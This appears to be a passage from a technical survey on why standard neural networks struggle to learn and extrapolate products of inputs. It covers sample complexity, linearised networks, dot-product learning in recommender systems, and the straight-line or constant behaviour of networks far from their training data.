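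Reusing examples can help even more. In *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) trained on z³ − 3z with 5,000 inputs and batches of 15,000 examples. The weights turned toward the right direction within two steps when each step reused the same batch, but not when each step used new examples.

The first gradient step changes each unit's weighted sum on a training example by an amount that depends on that example's label. When training uses the same example again, the unit's response already contains information about the label. The second step then acts as if it were training on a nonlinear function of the labels, which may have a linear part that the original labels lacked.

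The relevant measure is then the generative exponent, the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can produce. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) states that for a polynomial that depends on only one direction of the input, the generative exponent is 2 if the polynomial is even and 1 otherwise, however high its information exponent is. *The Generative Leap* (2025) extends the idea to several directions.

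Products benefit less from reusing batches because of their symmetry. Flipping the signs of both x1 and x2 leaves x1·x2 unchanged, so no function of the product correlates with x1 or x2 alone. Dandi and colleagues show that gradient descent with reused batches cannot find such directions in a fixed number of steps when the number of examples is proportional to d. One of their hard cases is x1·x2·x3.

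Even so, transformed labels can contain useful information about long products of Gaussian inputs. The square of x1·x2·x3 is x1²·x2²·x3², which tends to be larger when x1² is large. The squared labels therefore have a second-order correlation with each input separately, whereas the original labels have only a third-order correlation with all three inputs together. Abbe and colleagues cite a specialized algorithm by Sitan Chen and Raghu Meka that needs only about d examples, up to logarithmic factors, to learn polynomials of Gaussian inputs that depend on few directions, regardless of the leap. Squaring the labels doesn't help with parities because their square is always 1.

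For a product of two factors, using the whole dataset at every step of gradient descent can reduce the number of examples needed by only a logarithmic factor. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (Kovačević, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with one-pass SGD on the target (θ·x)², which is a square, like each half of the squaring identity. One-pass SGD needs about d·log d examples to learn it.

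Reusing the data did not help when the weights were trained to maximize correlation with the target, because a few examples with very large values dominated the average. With the square truncated at large values, about d examples were enough, where d is the number of inputs. Gradient descent on the truncated square, using squared loss and small starting weights, recovered θ exactly in about log d steps, and log d is about 14 for a million inputs.

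### Inputs between 1 and 2

The running example lacks the symmetry that hides a product, because it contains the linear terms 1.5(a + b) as well as the interaction term ab, where a and b are the inputs' deviations from their means. The linear terms correlate with each input separately, so x1 and x2 would stand out even among thousands of irrelevant inputs. *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions* (2025) proves more generally that a random shift in the inputs' means typically produces linear terms large enough to make learning efficient. The proof covers functions of one direction of Gaussian inputs and functions of a few two-valued inputs, which include short parities.

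But those linear terms also account for about 98% of the variance, so little of the loss remains once the network has fitted the plane. The gradient for the interaction is also weak. Consider a hidden unit whose activation function bends only slightly over the training range, with slope σ′ and second derivative σ″ at the center. The two parts of the target contribute these amounts to the gradient for w1, apart from a shared factor:

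- linear terms: 1.5·σ′·E[a²] = σ′/8
- interaction term: σ″·w2·E[a²b²] = σ″·w2/144

If σ′ and σ″ are equal and w2 = 1, the linear contribution is 18 times as large as the interaction's. For inputs between 1.1 and 1.2, it is 1,380 times as large. Moving the range away from zero leaves the interaction's contribution as strong as before but adds a much stronger linear one, which training follows first.

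Research on other models finds the same order. *A Compositional Kernel Model for Feature Learning* (2025) proves that, in a model with one adjustable weight per input, single-variable effects influence the loss from the start, while an input that matters only through an interaction begins to influence it once the other inputs in that interaction are active. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) argues that, after an initial phase, deep networks learn interactions among few inputs before those among many. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026) also measured this order during training. In this order, a product of two inputs is one of the simpler interactions, and only single-variable effects come before it.

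The order in which a network learns parts of its target also depends on the training algorithm. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with a spectral version related to Muon, a recent optimizer. In two-layer networks without activation functions, ordinary gradient descent starting from small weights learns the components of the target one at a time, strongest first, while the spectral version learns them all at the same speed. These networks cannot represent a product, so the result does not show that Muon would find one sooner.

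Equal means add a difficulty, because the linear part of the running example then depends only on a + b, while by the squaring identity the interaction also depends on a − b. The linear part therefore helps the network find a + b but not a − b. Abbe and colleagues discuss the Gaussian version, x1 + x2 + x1x2, which equals (1 + x1)(1 + x2) − 1. Its leap appears to be 1 but becomes 2 when the variables are x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. They conclude that about d steps are not enough in a standard theoretical limit for very wide networks, and conjecture that increasing this number by a factor of a power of log d would be enough. If the two means differed, the interaction would include a product of the direction already found and the missing one, which would act as the next stair.

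There is less theory on such mixed targets than on pure products. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) notes that most earlier studies either assume the target has no linear part or remove it before analyzing the rest, and that keeping it complicates the dynamics.

These problems cause little delay when there are only two inputs. The rates above describe how training slows as d grows, and for d = 2 a random weight vector of length 1 already has entries of about 0.7. The network has no irrelevant inputs to rule out, and the interaction's gradient, though small, is present from the start. Standard networks therefore fit a product of two inputs easily within the training range. In Aguilar and colleagues' chemistry experiment, for example, the error was 0.5%.

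## How fitting a product turns into overfitting

A good fit to the training examples is weak evidence that a network has learned to multiply its inputs. A network overfits when its error is low on the training examples but much higher on new ones. This can happen even when both sets of examples come from the same range, because a flexible network can match its training examples without computing the product.

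### A perfect fit that ignores one input

A ReLU network can reach zero training error on 100 random examples of y = x1·x2, with both inputs between 1 and 2, even if its output does not depend on x2. No two examples share exactly the same x1, so straight lines can join all the points in order of x1. The network needs 99 hidden units to draw these lines.

For a new example, this network mixes the answers of two training examples with similar x1 but unrelated x2. The error is therefore about x1 times the difference between the true x2 and a random mixture of two other x2 values. The average of x1² is 7/3 and the variance of that difference is 5/36, so the mean squared error is about 0.32 and R² is about 0.15. More training examples don't improve this score if the network keeps adding creases to fit them. The plane from the running example has an R² of 0.98, even though it misses every training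 point slightly.

Gradient descent avoids such a poor solution when there are only two inputs, but the example shows how creases around the sample points can fit whatever the rest of the network doesn't. Something similar happens in very wide networks with many inputs, where the theory is exact enough for us to calculate how many examples the network needs to learn a product.

### Regression on fixed features

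In a sufficiently wide network, training can fit the data while barely moving any single weight. The network then behaves like its first-order Taylor expansion around the starting weights:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + Σ_j Δv_j·σ(w_j·x) + Σ_j v_j·σ′(w_j·x)·(Δw_j·x).

Here f₀ is the network before training, w_j and v_j are the starting weights of unit j, and Δ marks the changes that training makes. Only the changes are adjustable, so this is linear regression on features fixed by the random starting weights. Researchers call this model a linearised network, or the neural tangent kernel.

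Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, calculated how many examples such a regression needs. Their inputs are uniformly distributed on a sphere in d dimensions, scaled so that each input has variance 1. At infinite width, the trained part of the prediction has the form

f̂(x) = Σ_i a_i·h(t_i), with t_i = x·x_i/d,

where the sum runs over the training examples x_i. Training sets the coefficients a_i, and the architecture determines the function h. The number t_i measures how similar x is to example i.

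An example's similarity t to itself is 1, but its similarity to a new input is typically about 1/√d, or 0.1 for d = 100 input variables. Expanding h in powers of t therefore gives linear, quadratic and cubic terms of order 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 for a new input, while every power of t equals 1 at the training example itself. The higher-order terms form a narrow spike around each example, which can match the example's label while hardly changing the prediction elsewhere.

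The small quadratic terms add up to a reliable estimate of the target's quadratic part if there are enough examples, but otherwise they only help to form spikes. Ghorbani and colleagues proved that if the number of examples is well above d^ℓ but well below d^(ℓ+1), the model learns the part of the target with degree up to ℓ and misses the rest on new inputs. The training error can still be close to zero.

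A product of k different inputs has degree k, so learning it takes on the order of d^k examples, where d is the total number of inputs. For 100 inputs, that means about 10,000 examples for a product of two and a million for a product of three. With far fewer examples, the linearised network predicts the product no better than a constant does.

The running example shows how easily this failure can escape notice. After rescaling so that each input's deviation from its mean has variance 1, the target is

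(5.2 + z1)(5.2 + z2) = 27 + 5.2(z1 + z2) + z1·z2.

Suppose z1 and z2 are two of d = 1,000 inputs on the sphere. With 30,000 examples, well above d but well below d², the theory predicts that a linearised network learns the linear part of the target but not the product z1·z2. Even so, its training error can be near zero and its R² on new examples about 0.98.

These results hold in the limit of large d. In simulations with 30 and 50 inputs, a finite-width version of the model also did no better than a constant guess on a sum of cubic terms, but it learned a quadratic target, as the theory predicts for its width.

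Ordinary networks can do better because their weights move. *Identifying good directions to escape the NTK regime* (2022) notes that networks far outperform their linearised versions in practice, and that kernels cannot adapt to targets that depend on only a few directions. According to *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials with Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2023), networks with one hidden layer can learn such polynomials, and the number of examples they need does not grow faster with d when the degree is higher. For a product of two inputs, online SGD needs only about d examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, whereas a linearised network needs about d². Ordinary networks need fewer examples because their units turn toward the relevant inputs. This helps much less when every input is relevant, as in a dot product.

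### Learning a dot product from examples

The dot product of two lists p and q, each with d numbers, is p1·q1 + … + pd·qd. *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited* (Rendle, Krichene and colleagues, 2020) is a Google study of recommender systems. Its main synthetic experiment tests whether a standard network can learn the dot product from examples. Recommender systems represent each user and each item, such as a film, by a list of numbers called an embedding. The dot product of the two embeddings is a common estimate of how much the user will like the item.

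The researchers drew random Gaussian embeddings for a set of users and items. They sampled 100 user–item pairs per user and labeled each pair with its dot product plus Gaussian noise. They trained on 90% of the pairs and tested on the other 10%. A second test set contained only new embeddings from the same distribution.

The network received the two embeddings side by side, as 2d inputs. It had three hidden layers of ReLU units, with widths 4h, 2h and h, where h was d/2, d or 2d. When h = d, the network had about 18d² weights, or roughly 295,000 for d = 128. The researchers trained the networks with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, and averaged the results of five runs.

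They chose the scale to resemble the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.85, so predicting with the true dot product gave a root-mean-square error of 0.85, while always guessing zero gave 1.13. They measured how far the network's error exceeded 0.85. They considered an excess of 0.001 significant and 0.01 very large by the standards of such contests. Netflix contestants took about a year to lower the best error from 0.8712 to 0.8616.

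The networks improved with more data and wider layers, and they also worked on new embeddings. But for d = 128 and 128,000 users, or about 11.5 million training examples, the excess was still above 0.02. The dot product's variance is 1.13² − 0.85², or 0.55, so an excess of 0.02 means the network missed about 6% of that variance. The network had learned most of the dot product, but not accurately enough to be a good substitute for the formula.

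A much simpler method, ordinary linear regression on all squares and pairwise products of the inputs, would probably have done better. The 256 inputs give 32,896 such terms, and with 11.5 million independent examples the regression would have an excess of only about 0.001. The experiment's examples were not fully independent, because they shared users and items, but the comparison suggests that a lack of information in the data was not the main obstacle.

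Rendle and colleagues reported errors on the two test sets but not on the training set, so their results don't show how much of the excess error came from fitting noise and how much from incomplete training.

### How wide the layer has to be

Capacity does not explain the whole error either. Two ReLU units can approximate a square with ReLU(s − c) + ReLU(−s − c), which is flat in the middle and rises on both sides. Four units can therefore approximate a product through the squaring identity. If the inputs are Gaussian and c is about 0.8 standard deviations of s, these four units explain about 97% of the product's variance. A network with h = d has 4d units in its first layer, enough for four per product. Setting its weights by hand in this way would give an excess of about 0.011 in the experiment, roughly half of what remained after training.

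Alex Beutel and colleagues had studied width earlier in *Latent Cross* (2018), a paper about a recommender system used at YouTube. They investigated how large a ReLU network must be to learn low-rank products, meaning sums of a few products of embedding entries. According to Rendle and colleagues, the embeddings had only one or two entries, each factor had 100 distinct embeddings, and the experiment measured training error. It therefore tested whether the network could fit the products it was trained on, whereas the dot-product experiment tested predictions for new pairs.

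Beutel and colleagues concluded that feeding context, such as time or location, into a standard network as ordinary inputs is an inefficient way to capture interactions between inputs, known as feature crosses. *DCN V2* (2020), a paper on large-scale ranking systems, cites this work for the view that standard networks are inefficient at even approximating crosses of two or three features. Recommender researchers still build multiplication into their networks. For example, *Expand More, Shrink Less* (2026) analyzes a component that multiplies one weighted sum by the activation of another, which supplies second-degree terms directly.

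### The dispute over recommender systems

Real ratings test this less directly because nobody knows whether a dot product is the right formula for them. The usual method, matrix factorization, learns an embedding for every user and item and scores each user-item pair by the dot product of their embeddings. *Neural Collaborative Filtering* (2017) proposed replacing the dot product with a standard network that learns how to combine the embeddings.

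Rendle and colleagues repeated the comparison on data from MovieLens, a film-rating site, and from Pinterest. For each user, each model ranked one hidden item among 100 random ones. Matrix factorization beat the standard network on both datasets, on both ranking measures and at every embedding size from 16 to 192. They also compared matrix factorization with a hybrid of a network and a weighted dot product. At size 192, matrix factorization placed the hidden item in the top ten for 72.9% of MovieLens users and 89.0% of Pinterest users, compared with 70.9% and 87.8% for the hybrid.

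Part of the gap may reflect tuning. Rendle and colleagues tuned their matrix factorization carefully but took the standard network's results from the 2017 paper, and they acknowledge that a better setup might improve those results. The 2017 paper also included a dot product with a learned weight on each term. It multiplies the embeddings too, but it performed much worse than Rendle and colleagues' plain dot product. They suggest that the learned weights undermined regularization, the penalty on large embeddings. Training can shrink the embeddings and enlarge the unpenalized weights to compensate, which lowers the penalty without changing any prediction.

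Kurovski and Wilhelm (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low-rank Approximations for Collaborative Filtering*, separated learning the embeddings from learning to combine them. They trained networks on a smaller MovieLens dataset with two kinds of input: the two embeddings side by side, or their element-wise product, the list p1·q1, …, pd·qd. Some runs started from random embeddings and others from embeddings already learned by matrix factorization. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank for each setup, which is higher when relevant films appear nearer the top.

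| Model | Random starting embeddings | Embeddings from matrix factorization |
|---|---|---|
| Network, embeddings side by side | 0.0369 | 0.0444 |
| Network, element-wise product | 0.0445 | 0.0473 |
| Matrix factorization alone | 0.0436 | – |

Supplying the product raised the score by about 20%, but so did supplying good embeddings. The network could therefore combine good embeddings well enough for this task, but it struggled to learn the embeddings and how to combine them at the same time. Kurovski and Wilhelm used the test set to decide when to stop training, so the scores are probably somewhat too high.

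The main theoretical reply came from Xu, Ruan and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Neural vs. Matrix-Factorization Collaborative Filtering*. They argue that neither method is better in general. In the limit of infinite width, they prove, both turn into kernel methods with the same kind of similarity between two different user–item pairs:

K = a + b·[same item] + c·[same user].

Each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The constants a, b and c depend on the model.

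This result gives the two methods similar power, but the formula also implies that neither can use an interaction to predict an unseen pair. The prediction is a weighted sum of similarities to the training pairs. The a terms add up to a constant, the b terms depend only on the item, and the c terms depend only on the user. The prediction therefore has the form f(user) + g(item), which cannot represent a product. Matrix factorization contains an explicit dot product, but it also fails to capture the interaction when its embeddings barely move from their random starting values.

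Xu and colleagues compare upper bounds on the error for models of practical size. If the task is to fill in missing pairs among known users and items, the part of the bound that reflects the model's complexity shrinks as 1/n for matrix factorization but only as 1/√n for the network, where n is the number of training pairs. If the test pairs are instead new random draws, and training corrects for some items being shown more often than others, the network has the better bound. Their experiments with MovieLens data agreed with both predictions.

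The reply therefore weakens any general claim that dot products make better recommendations, but it does not overturn the synthetic experiment, where the dot product was the correct answer by construction and the network still approximated it poorly.

### What more data, width and regularization can do

More data helps a network put its creases in better places, but its width limits the gain. The 12-unit network that Rocha and colleagues trained on x² still had an error of 0.052 with 150 points. Twelve creases make 13 pieces, and the smallest possible error with 13 pieces is about 0.027, so even unlimited data could only have halved the error.

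A network that fits its training points can also be wrong between them. Rocha and colleagues trained a network with ten units on x² between −1 and 4. Its output matched x² only at isolated points and was off by up to 0.27 elsewhere.

If the network has to cover the space of d inputs with small flat pieces, it needs on the order of ε^(−d/2) pieces to keep the error below ε for a generally curved function. For an error of 0.01, that is about 100 pieces for two inputs and ten billion for ten. A network that has learned the sums and differences in the squaring identity avoids this growth, because it only has to approximate functions of one variable.

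Rendle and colleagues observed that the number of examples needed to learn a dot product grew roughly as (d/ε)^α, where ε is the excess error and α is between 1 and 2. At that rate, lowering the excess error from 0.02 to 0.001 would take 20 to 400 times as much data. For d = 128, that would be at least 230 million examples.

Widening a network lowers the smallest error it can reach but does not by itself reduce the number of examples it needs, because the d^k requirement already assumes infinite width. Too few hidden units can also prevent learning, even with unlimited data. Ghorbani and colleagues show that a network in which only the output weights are trained needs on the order of d² hidden units to learn a product of two inputs.

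Regularization can stop a network from fitting noise, but it cannot add a missing interaction. For linearised networks, the lower limit on the error holds for every choice of the coefficients a_i, so no penalty on them can push the error below it.

A penalty can even shrink the interaction more than the linear terms. Suppose a linear regression on the running example uses the deviations a and b and their product ab as inputs, with a penalty on the squared coefficients. The penalty multiplies each coefficient by V/(V + λ), where V is the variance of that input and λ is the penalty's strength. The variance is 1/12 for a and b but only 1/144 for ab. With λ = 1/144, the coefficients of a and b keep 92% of their size, while the coefficient of ab keeps 50%.

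## What a trained network outputs beyond its data

A trained network produces an output for any input, however far it lies from the training data. Far enough out, a ReLU network's output follows a straight line in every direction, while a product curves. This holds for every setting of the weights, so better training cannot prevent it. Training affects which line the network follows and how far out the line begins.

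### Why a ReLU network ends in a straight line

Move outward from the origin along a ray, so that the input is t·u, where u is a fixed direction and t is the distance. For a unit in the first layer, the weighted sum is

s(t) = t·(w·u) + c.

This is a straight line in t, so it crosses zero at most once. Beyond the crossing, the unit is either always on, with output s(t), or always off, with output 0. The layer has a finite number of units, so there is a last crossing, after which all its outputs are straight lines in t. The second layer takes weighted sums of these lines, which are also straight lines, and the argument repeats up to the output. Past some distance, no unit in the network switches on or off, and

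f(t·u) = α·t + β,

where α and β depend only on the direction. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, prove this for ReLU networks of any depth and width, with no assumption about training.

Along the same ray, the product x1·x2 equals t²·u1·u2. Unless the ray lies on an axis, where the product is zero, the gap between the product and the network's linear output grows as t². The linear output becomes negligible beside the product, so the relative error approaches 100%.

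A product is linear in some directions. If x2 is fixed at 5, for example, x1·x2 is a line in x1 with slope 5, and a ReLU network could match that line however far it extends. But the slope is different for every value of x2, and the network has finitely many linear pieces, so it can have only finitely many slopes.

In the running example, the product on the diagonal x1 = x2 = s is s², which has slope 4 at s = 2, the corner of the training range. A network that fits the training range perfectly and then continues in a straight line with that slope gives 4 + 4·4 = 20 at s = 6, where the product is 36. The 31-unit network built by hand earlier gave 19.75 at the same point.

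### How fast the gap grows

Rocha and colleagues work through the case of x² with training inputs between −3 and 3. At x = 3, the parabola has height 9 and slope 6, so a ReLU network that matches it there continues as 6x − 9. The gap is

x² − (6x − 9) = (x − 3)²,

the square of the distance from the edge of the training range.

| x | Network (6x − 9) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 15 | 16 |
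| 6 | 27 | 36 |
| 30 | 171 | 900 |
| 300 | 1,791 | 90,000 |

A real network's last slope usually differs slightly from the tangent's. With 12 equal pieces, the last one runs from 2.5 to 3 and has a slope of 5.5, which lowers the prediction at x = 30 to about 157. More units and more data inside the range bring the last piece closer to the tangent, but the tangent is still wrong by (x − 3)².

### How soon the line begins

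The argument about crossings does not show where the last crossing lies. A network could have creases far outside its data, where no example constrains them. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with a theorem about trained networks.

Their Theorem 1 concerns a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained with squared loss in the linearised regime. That means the network is infinitely wide, its random starting weights have a particular scale, and gradient descent takes infinitely small steps. For any direction v and any step h > 0,

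[f((t + h)·v) − f(t·v)]/h → β_v as t → ∞,

where the slope β_v depends on the training data and the direction. To bring the slope within ε of β_v, it is enough to go out to a distance of order 1/ε.

An infinitely wide network has no last crossing, so the earlier argument does not apply to it, but a simple count of units still suggests the rate. A unit switches beyond distance t only if |w·v| is smaller than |c|/t, and for random weights the share of such units shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

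Xu and colleagues then checked finite networks, with one or three hidden layers of 64, 128 or 512 units. They trained the networks on simple functions of one, two or eight inputs. The training inputs lay either within 0.5 or 1 of zero in each coordinate or on a sphere of radius 0.5 or 1. For each of more than 2,000 combinations of data and settings, they chose 5,000 random directions. Along each direction, they collected about 100 predictions, starting at the edge of the training region and continuing for ten times its radius, and fitted a straight line to them.

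More than 96% of these fits had an R² above 0.99. (This figure is from the paper's appendix; the main text has "always".) A linear fit can have a high R² even when the function is curved, as the plane in the running example showed. But a line fitted to an exact parabola over the same stretch would have an R² of only about 0.96, so most of these networks were straighter than the quadratic functions they might have been learning. In most directions, the line began right at the edge of the data.

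As a result, the networks failed on quadratic targets, and on sums of cosines and of square roots, when test inputs reached up to 10 in each coordinate. Xu and colleagues credit Barnard and Wessels (1992) and Haley and Soloway (1992) with early demonstrations that standard networks extrapolate poorly on simple polynomials. The newer work adds a general pattern that predicts which targets networks will fail on.

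### When the line is the right answer

By the same pattern, networks should extrapolate well when the target is also straight along every ray from the origin. Xu and colleagues' networks extrapolated linear targets well across many settings. With suitable settings, they also extrapolated the sum of absolute values |x1| + … + |xd|, which has creases but is straight along each ray.

Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the network from Theorem 1 learns a linear target β·x, a weighted sum of the inputs with no constant. The support of the training distribution must contain a connected set that every ray from the origin meets, such as a cube around the origin. The network's prediction then converges to β·x at every point, however distant, as the number of examples grows. A companion lemma shows that 2d examples are enough for an exact result if they consist of d mutually perpendicular inputs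 and their negatives. Xu and colleagues regard the lemma as mainly of theoretical interest because the examples must be chosen carefully.

The condition on directions also mattered in their experiments. They trained networks on linear functions of up to 32 inputs, with values within 5 or 10 of zero, and tested them with values up to 50. The error was small when the training data covered all directions, but much larger when they fixed one input at a constant or restricted some inputs to one sign.

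Inputs between 1 and 2 fail this condition because they cover only the directions between about 27 and 63 degrees from the origin. Theorem 2 therefore does not guarantee correct extrapolation from this range, even for the sum x1 + x2.

Rocha and colleagues distinguish two requirements for extrapolating correctly. The network must be able to represent the target exactly, and the training data must be enough to identify the target among the functions the network can represent. For a ReLU network, the second requirement means that all the target's creases must lie inside the training range. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with 50 teeth, but if it is trained on only three of them, it cannot infer the other 47. On |x|, which has a single crease at zero, a ReLU network trained on an interval around zero extrapolated with essentially no error.

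They go further and argue that success returns as soon as the target falls within the representable class. The identity function is a counterexample.

### The identity function

Trask and colleagues trained their ReLU networks to reproduce numbers between −5 and 5 as part of a larger comparison of activation functions. Only the activation function differed between networks, which all had three hidden layers of eight units and the same training procedure. The table gives their average errors for numbers between −1000 and 1000, again relative to always answering zero.

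| Activation function | Relative error |
|---|---|
| tanh | 98.7% |
| Sigmoid | 98.6% |
| ReLU | 16.7% |
| Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU | 7.5% |
| PReLU, which learns its slope for negative sums | 2.9% |
| None | 0.0% |

A ReLU network can represent the identity exactly, and the training range surrounds zero, so both of Rocha and colleagues' requirements hold. Yet the networks' final slopes differed from the correct slope of 1 by about 0.17 on average. An ordinary small network can therefore fail to extrapolate a target that it can represent. This is consistent with Theorem 2, which assumes one infinitely wide hidden layer and unlimited data.

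The tanh networks did hardly better than always outputting zero. Their average error was 493.65, the same as that of a function that returns its input near zero and then stays flat at about ±6.4. PReLU networks did much better because a PReLU unit can learn a slope close to 1 for negative sums, which makes it almost linear. Being almost linear helps with the identity but would not help with a product, which no linear function can match.

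### Other activation functions

Ziyin and colleagues also prove that a tanh network's output tends to a constant along every ray, again for any depth, width and weights. Each tanh unit levels off at −1 or 1, so the inputs to later layers stop changing. They note that similar proofs work for activation functions that approach tanh or ReLU for large inputs, such as Swish, which is similar to GELU.

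ReLU, GELU, tanh and the sigmoid all satisfy |σ(z)| ≤ A + B·|z| for every z, for some constants A and B. Each unit's output therefore grows at most linearly with distance from the origin, and so does any weighted sum of such outputs, however many layers the network has. The output of any fixed network built from these activations therefore grows more slowly than t².

Rocha and colleagues trained networks with 64 hidden units on x² between −3 and 3 and found that they failed in different ways outside that range. The sigmoid network's output leveled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, above the value of 9 that x² takes at the edge of the training range. It rose past 9 because some hidden units had not yet reached their limits at the edge and kept changing beyond it.

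GELU is less obvious. A single GELU unit grows on one side and approaches zero on the other, which might suggest that a GELU network diverges on one side only. But units with positive input weights grow to the right, units with negative input weights grow to the left, and a network that fits both arms of a parabola normally needs both kinds. In the simplest case,

GELU(z) + GELU(−z) = z·erf(z/√2),

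where erf is the error function, which approaches 1 for large positive inputs and −1 for large negative ones. The sum therefore approaches |z| on both sides.

The trained GELU network had 34 units with positive input weights and 30 with negative ones. Its final slope was 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left, close to the target's slopes of ±6 at the edges of the training range. It returned about 1,100 at x = 200 and about 1,180 at x = −200, but the target is 40,000 at both. In further runs with widths from 4 to 128, 14 of 15 networks diverged on both sides. The other network had only positive input weights after training, and its output went flat on the left.

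| Network trained on −3 to 3 | Shape far from the data | Output at x = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, continuing along the tangent | straight line | 1,191 |
| GELU, as measured | straight line | about 1,100 |
| Sigmoid, at the measured plateaus | constant | 20 to 23 |
| Target, x² | parabola | 40,000 |

Rocha and colleagues describe the sigmoid's failure as gentler because its output stays bounded, which is true for a target that also levels off but not for x². At x = 30, a plateau at 23 is wrong by 877, while the line 6x − 9 is wrong by 729. Between −6 and 6, the GELU network followed the parabola better than either of the others. The ranking of activation functions can therefore depend on how far the test inputs are from the training range.

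Ziyin and colleagues saw the same shapes in networks with 512 hidden units, trained on several functions, including x², with inputs from −5 to 5 but none between −1 and 1. Over 21 runs, the ReLU networks continued in straight lines beyond the data and the tanh networks flattened. The researchers' activation function, x + sin²(x), is better suited to repeating patterns and let a network continue a sine wave well beyond its data. But it also satisfies the growth bound, so a network using it cannot follow a product.

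Only an activation function that grows faster than a straight line can avoid the bound. The square, σ(z) = z², is the natural choice because two squaring units can compute a product exactly through the squaring identity. Xu and colleagues found that networks with quadratic activations extrapolated quadratic targets well with two layers of weights, but not with four.

A network with four layers of weights squares its values three times, so its output can contain powers of x up to x⁸. Suppose training on inputs between −1 and 1 leaves a small unwanted term, 0.001·x⁸. This term never exceeds 0.001 inside the training range, but at x = 10 it equals 100,000, while the target x² is 100. The deeper network can still represent x², but a small fitting error grows much faster than the target.

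### Networks that drift to a constant

Some networks' outputs approach a constant outside the training data even without saturating activation functions. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), Kang, Setlur and colleagues studied networks with many inputs, mostly image classifiers, on eight datasets. They compared ordinary test data with altered or unusual versions, such as noisy photographs and sketches. They measured how unusual a test set was by training a small model to tell it apart from the training data.

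As the inputs became more unusual, the predictions moved closer to the constant that would be the best single prediction for every input. For squared loss, this constant is the mean of the training targets. The pattern held for convolutional networks and transformers and for three loss functions, but not for every kind of input. Exceptions included adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network.

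Kang and colleagues traced the drift to a weakening signal. In the later layers, training inputs produce activity mostly in the few directions that the next layer's weights transmit strongly. Unusual inputs produce activity partly outside those directions, so less of it gets through at each layer, and eventually the biases largely determine the output. When the researchers set the signal at a late layer to zero, the remaining biases gave an output close to the best constant.

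This finding is compatible with linear continuation because the inputs differ from the training data in another way. Rotating a picture or adding noise changes its pattern without making the pixel values hundreds of times larger, whereas extrapolating a product usually means using larger inputs. In a ReLU network without biases, f(t·x) = t·f(x) for any positive t, so multiplying an input by ten multiplies the output by ten. Rocha and colleagues add that many large networks have bounded outputs or layers that rescale the signal, whereas the networks in the x² experiments had neither.

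Drifting to a constant would not predict the product correctly either. In the running example, the mean of the training targets is 2.25, which is even further from the correct 36 than the linear continuation's 20. Rocha and colleagues consider this failure more dangerous in one respect, because a plausible middling value arouses less suspicion than an obviously extreme one.

### How far stable extrapolation can reach

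Bounds on a network's growth mean that it cannot match a product arbitrarily far from the training data, but it could still predict the product somewhat beyond that data. In *Into the Danger Zone*, Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) work out when this is possible and how far it can extend. The training inputs are uniform between −1 and 1 in each variable, and the test inputs can lie anywhere between −ω and ω in each variable, where ω > 1.

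The theory covers holomorphic functions, which have a convergent power series around every point in a region of real and complex numbers. For example, 1/(x + 3) is holomorphic everywhere except at x = −3, where it becomes infinite. Such a point is called a singularity, and its distance from the training range limits extrapolation.

With one variable, the key quantity is

ζ(ω) = ω + √(ω² − 1).

The number ρ measures how far the function remains holomorphic beyond the training range. For 1/(x + 3), ρ is ζ(3), or about 5.8. The best polynomial of degree n has an error of order n·(ζ(ω)/ρ)^n on the larger interval. This error shrinks as n grows if ζ(ω) is smaller than ρ, which for 1/(x + 3) is true for any ω below 3.

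Extrapolation also magnifies small errors in the fit, by a factor that can reach n·ζ(ω)^n for a polynomial of degree n. With ω = 2 and n = 10, this is about 5 million. Keeping the factor small requires a lower degree for a given amount of data, so the error falls only as a power of the number of examples rather than exponentially.

With many variables, the condition takes into account how smooth the function is in each one. Let b_i be larger when the function is less smooth in variable i, and let ε be the total allowance for roughness. For some p between 0 and 1, the main requirement is

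Σ b_i·(ζ(ω_i)^(2/p − 1) − 1) < ε,

where ω_i is the reach of the box in variable i. The terms b_i·ζ(ω_i)^(2/p − 1) must also decay fast enough as i increases. If both conditions hold, the largest error anywhere in the box shrinks at a rate of about m^(1 − 1/p) with m noise-free examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. A smaller p gives a faster rate but a stricter condition. If later variables matter less and less, the box can even extend further and further in those variables.

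A product has no singularities, so these conditions set no upper limit on ω for x1·x2. The obstacle is the choice of network. Adcock and colleagues prove their result for polynomials, then for tanh networks specially built to imitate polynomials. The hidden weights of these networks can take only certain values, and the design depends on ω, so the user must know the size of the test box before training. Once trained, each network still levels off far enough outside the box, as Ziyin and colleagues' theorem implies. Adcock and colleagues acknowledge that these networks perform no better than the polynomials.

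The researchers also tested ordinary tanh networks, with 15 layers of width 150 and no information about ω, on formulas for an electrical circuit with six inputs and a piston with seven. The out-of-range error kept falling with more training data, but more slowly than the in-range error. For the circuit, the error fell roughly as m^(−0.4) within the training range and as m^(−0.19) at ω = 1.3, where m is the amount of training data. At those rates, halving the error takes about 6 times as much data in range and 38 times as much out of range. For the piston, the error fell roughly as m^(−0.44) in range and as m^(−0.21) at ω = 1.4.

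The condition may be stricter than necessary. In one experiment with polynomial fits, it did not guarantee any improvement for ω above about 1.34, but the error still fell with more data at ω = 1.8. Both values are small compared with those in a typical test of multiplication. For example, if the training range from 1 to 2 is rescaled to run from −1 to 1, an input of 6 becomes 9.

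## Training on one range and testing on another

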